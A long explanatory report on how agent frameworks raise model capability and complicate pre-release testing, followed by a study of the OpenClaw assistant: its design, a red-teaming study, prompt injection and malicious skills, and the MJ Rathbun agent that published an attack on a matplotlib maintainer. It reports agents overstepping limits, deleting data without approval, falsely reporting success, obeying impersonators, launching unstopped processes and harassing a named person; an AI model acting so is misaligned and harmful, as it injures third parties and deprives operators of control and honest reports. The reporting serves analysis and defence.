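SWE-agent's result fits a wider pattern. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods for improving a model after its main training, including tools, better prompts and agent frameworks. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing power the developer would have needed to get the same improvement from training alone. If a model trained with computing power *C* does as well with the method as a model trained with *C′* does without it, the gain is

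*C′* / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the method improves performance as much as five times the training would, but only on that test. Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Any extra training they needed typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. A coding agent called LATS needed no extra training and had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but it cost about 80 times as much to run.

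These are rough estimates, because Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results instead of running experiments. Some of the methods involve retraining the model, which customers of a closed model can do only if the provider offers it, but any customer can use prompts and agent frameworks. A very wide range of people could therefore extend the abilities of a model like GPT-4, even though only a few companies could afford the estimated $50 million in computing power alone to train one.

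### Newer models in simpler frameworks

SWE-agent's developers later released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a shell. According to its introductory page, *mini-swe-agent*, it scores more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench now uses it to compare models on equal terms.

Several groups have measured how much a model's score varies between frameworks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared a deliberately simple loop with the best public framework. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), collected scores from papers and leaderboards. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. The table includes results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of varied tasks that an agent must do by typing commands.

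| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | About 33% (simple loop) | 62.2% (best public framework) | *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9% (Anthropic's own) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 problems from SWE-bench Verified | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 95.1% (Claude Code) | Liu and Han |
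| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4% (Google's Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |

In software repair, the gap fell from 29 points with a 2024 model to 2 points with Claude Opus 5.5. Developers now train models specifically to work as coding agents, so the models need less help from special commands. Scores above 90% also leave little room for a gap.

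Some of the remaining differences are due to chance. When Liu and Han ran the same model in the same framework twice, the outcome changed on 13% of the 45 hardest problems. Switching frameworks also changed the outcome on 13%, while switching models changed it on 26%. No framework was consistently best. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, partly because it did not continue replies cut off by a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems.

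METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates how long a task can take a human before a model is more likely to fail at it than succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's simple loop. GPT-5 did no better in Codex, OpenAI's coding framework, than in METR's more elaborate one. METR noted that people mostly use the companies' products interactively, but in its tests the agents worked alone.

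The gap has not closed everywhere. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on the general-knowledge tasks that Auto-GPT had done badly on. He predicted that the framework would matter less for the most capable models, but the results did not support this. The largest gap between frameworks was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2 questions, when he excluded runs that hit a software fault, and 14 points when those runs counted as failures. The simplest framework had different web tools from the other two, which may account for part of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have done some of the planning that the better frameworks provided.

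The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also found that OpenAI's models did better in OpenAI's own framework, Codex, this time on a harder set of software problems. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% in Codex. The small GPT-5.4 nano gained much more, going from 37.4% to 52.1%.

Frameworks make a large difference when the context window is small, as it was for Auto-GPT. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a 20,480-token context window and 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 43 when it was given its full history in order, and 72 when the framework shortened old results and intervened if the agent repeated itself or stalled.

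These findings seem to conflict partly because the researchers compared different things. Liu and Han compared three mature general frameworks on work that all of them handle well. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, mostly to compare frameworks designed for particular tests with one general framework. They found that the choice of framework explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model did. In some cases, a specialised framework achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They warn that these specialised frameworks may fit their tests too closely to work well elsewhere. Most good frameworks may therefore do about equally well on ordinary coding jobs, but the choice can still matter a great deal for specialised ones.

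In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that success rates differed by no more than 8 points between three frameworks, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed 40-fold.

### Testing a model before release

Before selling a model, a provider may test it in one or a few agent frameworks. Customers will use others, including some that do not exist yet. SWE-agent came out in May 2024, about six months after the version of GPT-4 Turbo it used, so OpenAI could not have included it in tests before release. Aside from measurement error, a provider's score is therefore a lower bound on what outsiders can get from the model.

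Using the provider's own framework doesn't solve this. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Code and Gemini CLI scored 18 and 21 points lower than other developers' frameworks running the same companies' models. These scores come from a leaderboard, not a controlled experiment, and some competitors may have tuned their software to the test. But someone who wants to use a model for a particular harmful purpose can also tune a framework for it.

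Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing safeguards before a model reaches a level of ability the provider considers dangerous. Suppose a provider would restrict any model that could complete 15% of a set of dangerous tasks. If GPT-4 Turbo scored the same on those tasks as on SWE-bench Lite, it would complete 11% with the plain shell, which is under the limit, and 18% with SWE-agent, which is over it. A buffer of 5 points would lower the limit to 10%, so the provider would restrict the model even if it tested only with the plain shell.

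The right buffer size is hard to determine. For software repair, a few points might be enough if the provider already tests with a good framework. The results from Terminal-Bench and GAIA suggest that 20 points or more would be safer for other work, but a buffer that large would restrict many models that are not dangerous.

Gundlach and colleagues recommend that anyone trying to find a model's maximum abilities test several frameworks and take the best result. Even the best result can understate those abilities. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five frameworks running GPT-4o on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. The best framework solved 147 problems, but the five together solved 184. Some of the difference is luck, since five runs of a single framework would also together solve more problems than one run. But a person with a harmful goal can also try several times and may need to succeed only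 once.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix on GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off internet access. A provider needs to review what its agents did as well as count their successes.

The results also go out of date. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that models' scores improved significantly after it made a major upgrade to its framework, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Stronger models can now write frameworks for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), these frameworks raised GPT-5.4 mini's score in all 72 runs. A small model that was safe to sell when its provider tested it could therefore become more capable each time a stronger model comes out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded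 that policies on releasing AI systems may need to anticipate such improvements.

Coscientist raises a further difficulty for testing, because the framework supplied knowledge that GPT-4 lacked. It operated a laboratory device newer than GPT-4's training data by reading the manual. A provider that tested only the model's own knowledge of the device might have concluded that the model could not operate it. A useful test would have to include the manuals, search tools and equipment that an outsider could connect.

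The provider of a closed model can repeat its tests after release, and can add filters or restrict access if a new framework makes the model dangerous. Retesting is fairly easy with a framework like SWE-agent, whose developers published both the code and the scores. It is harder when outsiders keep their framework private. The Carnegie Mellon researchers, for example, withheld Coscientist's full code and prompts for safety reasons.

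## OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free program that turns an AI model into a personal assistant with access to its operator's computer. It runs all the time, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, keeps notes from one conversation to the next, and can run commands, browse the web and send messages. Auto-GPT was an attempt at much of this in 2023 with a far weaker model, but it worked on one set of goals at a time and ran only when somebody started it.

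### Five names in ten weeks

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. It grew out of an assistant he had built called Clawd, after Anthropic's Claude. By January the program was called Clawdbot. Anthropic complained that this name infringed its trademark. The complaint didn't affect what the software could do, but it led Steinberger to rename the program Moltbot on January 27, 2026, keeping the project's lobster theme. Three days later he settled on OpenClaw, because Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

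OpenClaw gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. By March 2, it had 247,000, well above AutoGPT's total after three years.

On February 14, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. Anyone can still copy and change the code under the MIT licence. The foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, with faster installation, a redesigned interface and sessions that several people can share.

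### The gateway and its files

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that the operator leaves running on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine. It connects the model to the operator's chat apps, files, browser and accounts. The operator chooses the model, which can be Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek or a model running on the operator's own hardware. E2B's setup guide, *OpenClaw gateway*, gives a single command that selects GPT-5.2.

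One OpenClaw agent differs from another mostly in the text files in its folder. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md describes a personality and tone, and USER.md records the user's preferences. Long-term memories go into MEMORY.md, and each day has its own log. The gateway puts the main files into the model's input, so an agent can recall a preference from months ago without any change to the model's weights. The agent can also edit these files, including its own instructions.

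The standard instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* include the line "You wake up fresh each session" and say that the files give the model continuity. They also require the model to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, and before running destructive commands. No separate program enforces these instructions.

Skills extend what the agent can do. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, such as how to use a particular calendar service, and sometimes code. Operators can write their own skills or install other people's from ClawHub, an online marketplace.

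OpenClaw can also start work without a message from anyone. In the original design, called the heartbeat, the gateway sent the model a prompt every 30 minutes. The January version, preserved in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), told the model to read a checklist, consider outstanding tasks and "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed code and the user saw nothing.

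At that rate, the model gets 48 prompts a day. If each request contained 20,000 tokens of instructions, memory and history, the agent would use 960,000 input tokens a day on these prompts alone. This became more expensive for some operators later in 2026, when flat-rate access for such agents ended.

Recent versions have replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a "Proactive check" that the setup process creates once, again with a default interval of 30 minutes. The operator can edit the check, and if they delete it, it stays deleted.

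### One message from arrival to action

Suppose an operator on a train sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to email a plumber about Friday morning. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* and its security documentation describe roughly the following sequence:

1. The gateway checks who sent the message. On most chat apps, a stranger gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the stranger until the operator approves it.
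2. The gateway finds the right conversation and puts the message in a queue, so that two runs do not interfere with each other.
3. It assembles the request from standing instructions, the workspace files, the available skills and tools, and the conversation so far.
4. It sends the request to the model's provider. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes this as a standard API call.
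5. The model proposes a tool call, such as a search of old emails for the plumber's address. OpenClaw checks that the call has the right format, runs it and returns the result to the model.
6. The model proposes a command that sends the email. If it follows the standard instructions, it shows the operator a draft first. If it doesn't, the default settings let the command run.
7. The model writes a closing reply, which the gateway delivers through WhatsApp. The gateway also saves a transcript on the operator's machine.

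By default, OpenClaw gives a model up to 48 hours to finish a run. The operator can remove that limit, or name fallback models that take over with a fresh 48 hours if the first one times out.

### What changed after Auto-GPT

| | Auto-GPT in spring 2023 | OpenClaw in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Up to five goals, typed into a terminal | Chat messages and standing text files |
| What starts a run | The user launches the program | A message, a schedule or another event |
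| Who can instruct it | The person at the keyboard | Anyone whose messages the operator lets through |
| Memory | Recent history and a searchable store, often wiped at the next start | Text files that last until someone changes them |
| Tools | A fixed list of commands, plus plugins | Shell, browser, files, messaging and skills |
| Approval of commands | Required unless the user turns it off | Not required unless the operator turns it on |
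| Model | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 | Models from many providers, or a local one |

OpenClaw reverses the earlier approval default by running shell commands on the operator's machine without asking. Its documentation calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The reasoning is that the program serves one trusted person, who would find constant prompts tiresome. Better models make this default more reasonable than it was in 2023, but an assistant that reads email also takes in text from people the operator doesn't trust.

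### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to Discord, and the researchers had helped the agents set up email accounts. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had unrestricted shell access and could change any file in their workspaces.

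The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible, so they did not estimate how often each one occurs. They report eleven cases and did not record every failed attempt.

In one case, a researcher who was not Ash's operator gave Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it offered to reset its whole email setup, asked for confirmation and went ahead. Ash lost access to its email, and its operator had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret had been deleted, but the message with the password was still in the online mailbox.

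Other researchers got private information by asking indirectly. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the full message. Another researcher claimed to be in a hurry, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine.

A researcher tried to impersonate Ash's operator by changing his Discord display name to the operator's. Ash noticed that his account ID had not changed and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted him as its operator. At his request, it deleted the files that held its memory and personality, and gave him administrative access. OpenClaw's pairing codes might have stopped this if the operator had not already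 approved the researcher's account.

The longest-lasting attack used Ash's memory. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it. He could still edit the document, and he later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and, without being asked, it shared the link with another agent.

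The researchers told two agents to respond to each other, and the agents kept talking for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of what a 50-step Auto-GPT run might use. More worryingly, when asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to spread a disguised malicious message to other agents, ignored instructions hidden in an image, and rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Doug and Mira together worked out how to download research papers on two differently configured machines.

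The agents usually asked their operators for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Software faults often stopped scheduled tasks from running, but the agents showed no more initiative after an update fixed some of the faults. Shapira and colleagues compare making the agents autonomous to traditional programming, with English instructions instead of code.

In one case, the model's provider, Moonshot, still controlled whether an agent could finish its replies. The agent, Quinn, repeatedly stopped in the middle of answers about the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai and about research on censorship in AI models, and Moonshot's service returned only "An unknown error occurred". Quinn's operator had given it every permission on its own machine but could not get the complete answers from Moonshot.

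### Accidents without an attacker

Operators have also had trouble when nobody was trying to trick the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described asking her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The task had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without waiting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

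Yue thought the size of her real inbox was to blame. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, OpenClaw replaces older parts of it with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary seems to have left out her instruction to wait. OpenClaw prompts the model to save important information before compaction, but the model has to identify what is important. An approval requirement in the gateway's settings would have remained in force, because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

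News reports that month also described Jack Luo, a computer science student who had told his agent to explore its abilities and join platforms for AI agents. He later found that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. He had not explicitly asked for this, and he said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

These incidents have several causes, and the operator could have changed some of them without a better model:

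| Incident | Model's error | Framework's part | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's email reset | Used an extreme remedy and reported a false success | Ran the command without approval | Unrestricted shell access, but no tool for deleting an email |
| The false operator | Trusted a display name | Carried no warning into the new channel | Let other people message the agent |
| Yue's inbox | Deleted emails without approval | Probably lost her instruction in compaction | Connected her real inbox with permission to delete |
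| Luo's dating profile | Read a broad instruction too broadly | Required no approval for new accounts | Told the agent to explore and join platforms |

The division is a matter of judgement. A very reliable model might have avoided all four incidents under the same settings, and stricter settings alone would have prevented most of them. In a separate, more serious case, an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

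### Exposed machines, unsafe skills and planted text

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default". It argues that the danger comes from combining untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged computer access in one loop, and a better model would not remove that combination.

*Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites a press report that 63% of the OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet lacked authentication, which left them open to anyone who found them. The figure doesn't cover all installations, because on an ordinary computer the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine unless the operator changes this. The container versions, which many people use on rented servers, are more exposed by default.

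Keeping the gateway off the internet didn't always protect an agent. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes a finding by the company Oasis Security that an operator could let a malicious web page take over an agent on the same computer just by visiting the page.

Skills carry a different risk, because the operator installs them deliberately. According to the same press report, 26% of 31,000 skills had exploitable vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities can be accidental, but some skills were malicious. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists a report by the security company Trend Micro on skills that spread Atomic, a program that steals data from Macs. Cisco's researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it secretly sent data to an outsider.

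ClawHub now scans skills and displays warnings. The listing for one skill, *Agent Memory Architecture*, warns of "sensitive or high-impact capabilities" and recommends a review, but still includes the install command. Many useful skills need sensitive access, so this kind of warning cannot distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model treats it as an instruction. This requires neither an exposed machine nor a bad skill. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that invents such attacks and builds the environments needed to carry them out. The paper tests it on seven agent frameworks like OpenClaw, each with four leading models. Against most combinations of framework and model, the attacks succeeded more than half the time. The attacker was automated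 and persistent, so these results do not mean that half of all malicious emails would work. But they date from October 2026 and are good evidence that stronger models have not solved the problem.

OpenClaw's developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection either. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that written instructions to the model are not enough, and advises operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model. It recommends that they first decide who may contact the agent, then limit what the agent can access, and rely on the model's judgement last. The maintainers usually take no action on a report of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past an access rule or other technical barrier, so operators are responsible for setting up those barriers.

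### Moltbook

Many people first heard of OpenClaw through Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on January 28, 2026. Humans were supposed to read it but not post. Agents posted about philosophy, religion and forming unions, and one viral post encouraged them to invent an encrypted language. Elon Musk called Moltbook the very early stages of the "singularity", hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence.

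It was often unclear who had written the posts. The site could not at first check that a poster was an AI, and a reporter for *Wired* posted there by copying the commands that agents used. The Mac Observer concluded that humans had directly produced most of the viral screenshots. Humans and agents both contributed to other posts. Ash, for example, published a long account of its email reset under the phrase "Nuclear options work", but only after its operator had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it.

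There were also far fewer people involved than agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. They got these figures from a database that Moltbook had left exposed. The keys that controlled the agents' accounts were exposed too. Schlicht had directed an AI assistant to write the site and said he "didn't write one line of code". Moltbook fixed the fault within hours of being told about it.

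The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data, but he also saw Moltbook as evidence that agents had become much more powerful in a few months. The posts are weak evidence of the agents' goals, but thousands of operators had evidently connected a model to an account and let it publish. Meta bought the site in March.

### Uses and safer setups

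Small businesses and freelancers also use OpenClaw for ordinary work, including researching potential customers, checking websites and updating sales records. Palo Alto Networks has security concerns about OpenClaw, but lists scheduling, shopping, email and summarising documents among its uses and calls it an always-available assistant "that works".

*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) gives an unusually long record of one researcher using agents of this general kind. Between January 31 and December 2, 2026, the main agent's logs recorded 15,220 messages in the user role, or about 50 a day, though some may have been automatic. By December, the agents had 1,627 memory files. These figures show sustained use, but they don't measure how much time the agents saved or how often they were wrong.

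In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus. By May, Microsoft was testing ClawPilot, a desktop product based on OpenClaw.

The current documentation describes a safer starting point than the early reports suggest. OpenClaw's *Security* describes "conservative defaults", including the local-only gateway, pairing codes for strangers and a list of approved groups. Non-owners can no longer use chat messages to make the agent change its schedule or the gateway, whatever the settings. A built-in audit looks for risky settings and can repair some of them. The documentation also includes a stricter configuration that denies shell access.

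OpenClaw still runs commands without approval by default, and the sandbox, which confines them to an isolated environment, is still optional. The Register criticised this in its review of version 2.0 and pointed out that OpenClaw stored passwords and API keys unencrypted. It concluded that the release made the program easier to install but not secure by default. One of OpenClaw's maintainers had warned in January that it was "far too dangerous of a project" for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

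NanoClaw, a smaller alternative, runs its agents inside containers from the start, so a manipulated agent can damage only what its container can reach. This mainly protects files and programs on the operator's computer. If the operator connects an email account, the agent can still send a harmful email from inside the container.

### China's restrictions on state bodies

In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted government agencies, state-owned companies and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers. The authorities were concerned about leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use.

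These restrictions applied to the people running the agent, not to the company selling the model. An employer can check its own computers for OpenClaw whichever model the program uses, so users cannot avoid the restrictions by switching models. The approach has a narrower reach than a provider closing accounts, because it does not affect private citizens or most companies.

The restrictions were not a general ban. Several local governments announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw, and the technology companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. Chinese developers had already adapted the program to work with DeepSeek's models and domestic messaging apps, so it could run in China without an American provider.

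## The OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer

Someone who encounters an OpenClaw agent online may be unable to find out who runs it or which model it uses. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, faced that problem in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking him for rejecting its code. Matplotlib is the most popular Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. The main account of the case is Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

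### A rejected speed-up

The agent used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. A reader of Shambaugh's third post traced the name to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans, which would fit OpenClaw's lobster theme.

During the night of February 10, the agent opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. The change replaced one way of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one in three places. According to Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, this cut the time for the operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

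Shambaugh closed the request because the task was "intended for human contributors". Poor AI-written submissions were taking up so much of the volunteers' time that matplotlib required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners. He later explained that he had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers eventually decided that the speed-up varied too much between machines to be worth the effort, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

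### The article and the apology

By the agent's account, two hours passed between its pull request and its public attack. It used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past work, and found at least seven performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted from him. One had made some code 25% faster, so the agent accused him of hypocrisy for rejecting its 36% improvement.

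The article, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. It blamed the rejection on prejudice and insecurity, and described Shambaugh as protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh found that it left out context and presented invented details as fact. It also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this". The agent posted a link to the article under the closed request.

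The agent then wrote *Two Hours of War*, which listed lessons including "Research is weaponizable". The agent's next steps included watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and collecting future incidents as evidence for the rights of AI contributors.

Shambaugh replied in the request's discussion thread that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would wait to see how the situation developed. He added that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. By February 12, the agent had apologised in the thread and in another blog post. It left the original article online and kept submitting code to other projects.

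About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. He thought the article was persuasive and that few readers had time to check its claims.

### Invented quotations in the press

Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the dispute in Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible ones.

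Ars Technica withdrew the article on Friday, February 13. It later admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and give the exact reason for the retraction, because some people had already concluded that the story about the agent was false.

He also thought the correction showed how reputation is supposed to work. Ars Technica's readers knew whom to blame, and the site had a good name to protect. The agent's operator was still unknown, so nothing people wrote about MJ Rathbun would damage that person's reputation.

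### The operator's statement

About February 17, six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the operator posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. The agent ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data.

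The operator told the agent to set up its own scheduled reminders to look for projects, write code and answer comments. They also told it to blog often, so they could read about its work without receiving messages. Shambaugh quotes the operator describing their supervision as "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

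OpenClaw's standard instructions require the agent to ask before posting in public, but the operator's usual answer undercut that rule, and publishing the article required no separate approval. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry response, the operator told it only that "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why they let it run for another six days.

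The statement included the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. The file began by telling the agent it was important and a "scientific programming God!" It told the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and swear where appropriate. A section headed "Don't stand down" told it to push back if humans or other AIs tried to bully or intimidate it.

The file also had a section called "The Only Real Rule", which forbade the agent to be "an asshole" or leak private information, then added, "Everything else is fair game." The agent clearly broke the first part of that rule with the article.

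Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It was a page of plain English, with none of the elaborate prompting people often use to get around a model's safety training. He quotes another writer, Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration".

### Whether someone ordered the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretending to be an agent wrote it or manually prompted a chatbot to write it.

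There is good evidence that the account was not run by a person posing as an agent. With help from a reader, Shambaugh compiled its GitHub activity and found that it was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours into that stretch. The agent also researched and wrote two posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have. The operator's statement differed from the agent's posts: it had spelling mistakes, rambled more, and used curly apostrophes instead of straight ones.

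The operator could still have ordered the article. Typing "write an article about him" takes only a few seconds, and the operator could message the agent at any point in those 59 hours. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

Shambaugh had other reasons to think it less likely that the operator ordered the attack. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which he thought did not fit someone trying to provoke people. It also wrote in a GitHub comment that it had received no guidance about arguing with maintainers until after the incident. But a person who wanted attention could have arranged an apology, and the operator controlled the account that posted the comment. Since most of the evidence against an order comes from the operator or from accounts they control, 20% may be too low.

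The operator could have provided much better evidence by publishing OpenClaw's transcripts. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub. Even a published transcript would need checking, because the operator could have edited it.

If nobody ordered the attack, the personality file probably contributed to it, because a model that has just read "Don't stand down" is more likely to treat a rejection as bullying. But the file did not require a personal attack, and the agent could have pushed back by asking Shambaugh to reconsider. The file may therefore have encouraged the attack, and the model may still have chosen it from several options. One case isn't enough to tell how often the same file would lead to the same result.

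It is also unclear who wrote the combative lines. The misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests a human wrote that line, but others read like AI writing, and OpenClaw's default file encourages the agent to edit that file. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. The agent might have picked up ideas on Moltbook, where it spent time early on. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some lines, the agent added others, and nobody paid close attention.

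### Several providers and one agent

The operator also said they had switched between models from several providers. In Shambaugh's paraphrase, this meant that "no one company had the full picture" of what the agent was doing. The paraphrase doesn't make clear whether the operator switched models to hide the agent's activity or for another reason, such as cost. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reported the switching, but both accounts rely on the operator's word.

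Switching models hides less than it might seem to, because each request includes the conversation so far. A provider that handled only one step could still receive a record of earlier ones. If the operator used one model for the whole two-hour attack, that model's provider probably received the rejection, the research on Shambaugh and the text of the article. It would not have seen what the agent did on other days with other models, but that matters more for spotting a pattern of abuse than for recognising this attack.

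A provider would also have had to realise that the requests were harmful. Looking up a programmer's past work is normal on GitHub, and so is writing a blog post about a disagreement. Shambaugh pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked for it on their websites. One of his readers replied that anyone who wanted one would instead ask for an emotional response to discrimination, which is how the agent presented its article.

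### Who could have stopped it

The operator could have prevented the attack most easily. They could have required approval for every public post while letting the agent write code freely, or read the blog they had set up for this purpose and removed the article. The virtual machine protected the operator from the agent's mistakes, but the agent could still publish anything about other people.

GitHub was also well placed to act, because it hosted the agent's account, the pull request and the blog. It could have removed the post or suspended the account without knowing which model the agent used. It would probably have needed a complaint first, since angry posts about rejected contributions are not unusual.

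OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all forbid harassment. The article has several features of harassment, including a named target, speculation about his psychology and an attempt to pressure him into changing a decision. But it was one article about a decision that Shambaugh had made in public, and an apology followed quickly, so a moderator could reasonably decide either way. The attack more clearly broke matplotlib's code of conduct, which requires contributors to behave respectfully, but the most the project could do was ban the agent from its own pages.

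The operator's lack of involvement would be a poor defence under these rules. Anthropic, for example, holds users responsible for what their agents do. But its policy would apply only if the operator had used Claude, and Shambaugh does not identify any of the models in his posts. If the article came from an open model running on the operator's own computer, no provider's usage policy would have covered the request.

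Shambaugh's posts mention no action by GitHub or a model provider. A provider may have privately warned the operator or closed an account, but the agent was still submitting code days after the attack, so any such action did not stop it. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's GitHub account online as a public record. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and by his fourth post the GitHub account was no longer active.

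Two readers of Shambaugh's third post reported that people had tried to interfere with the agent by filling its GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue. The string could have interrupted the agent while it was using Claude, but not after a switch to another company's model. It also seems to have affected Shambaugh's own research. Chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research his case, which he attributed to safety filters. The readers thought the string was a likelier cause, at least for Claude.

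### Why Shambaugh could not find the operator

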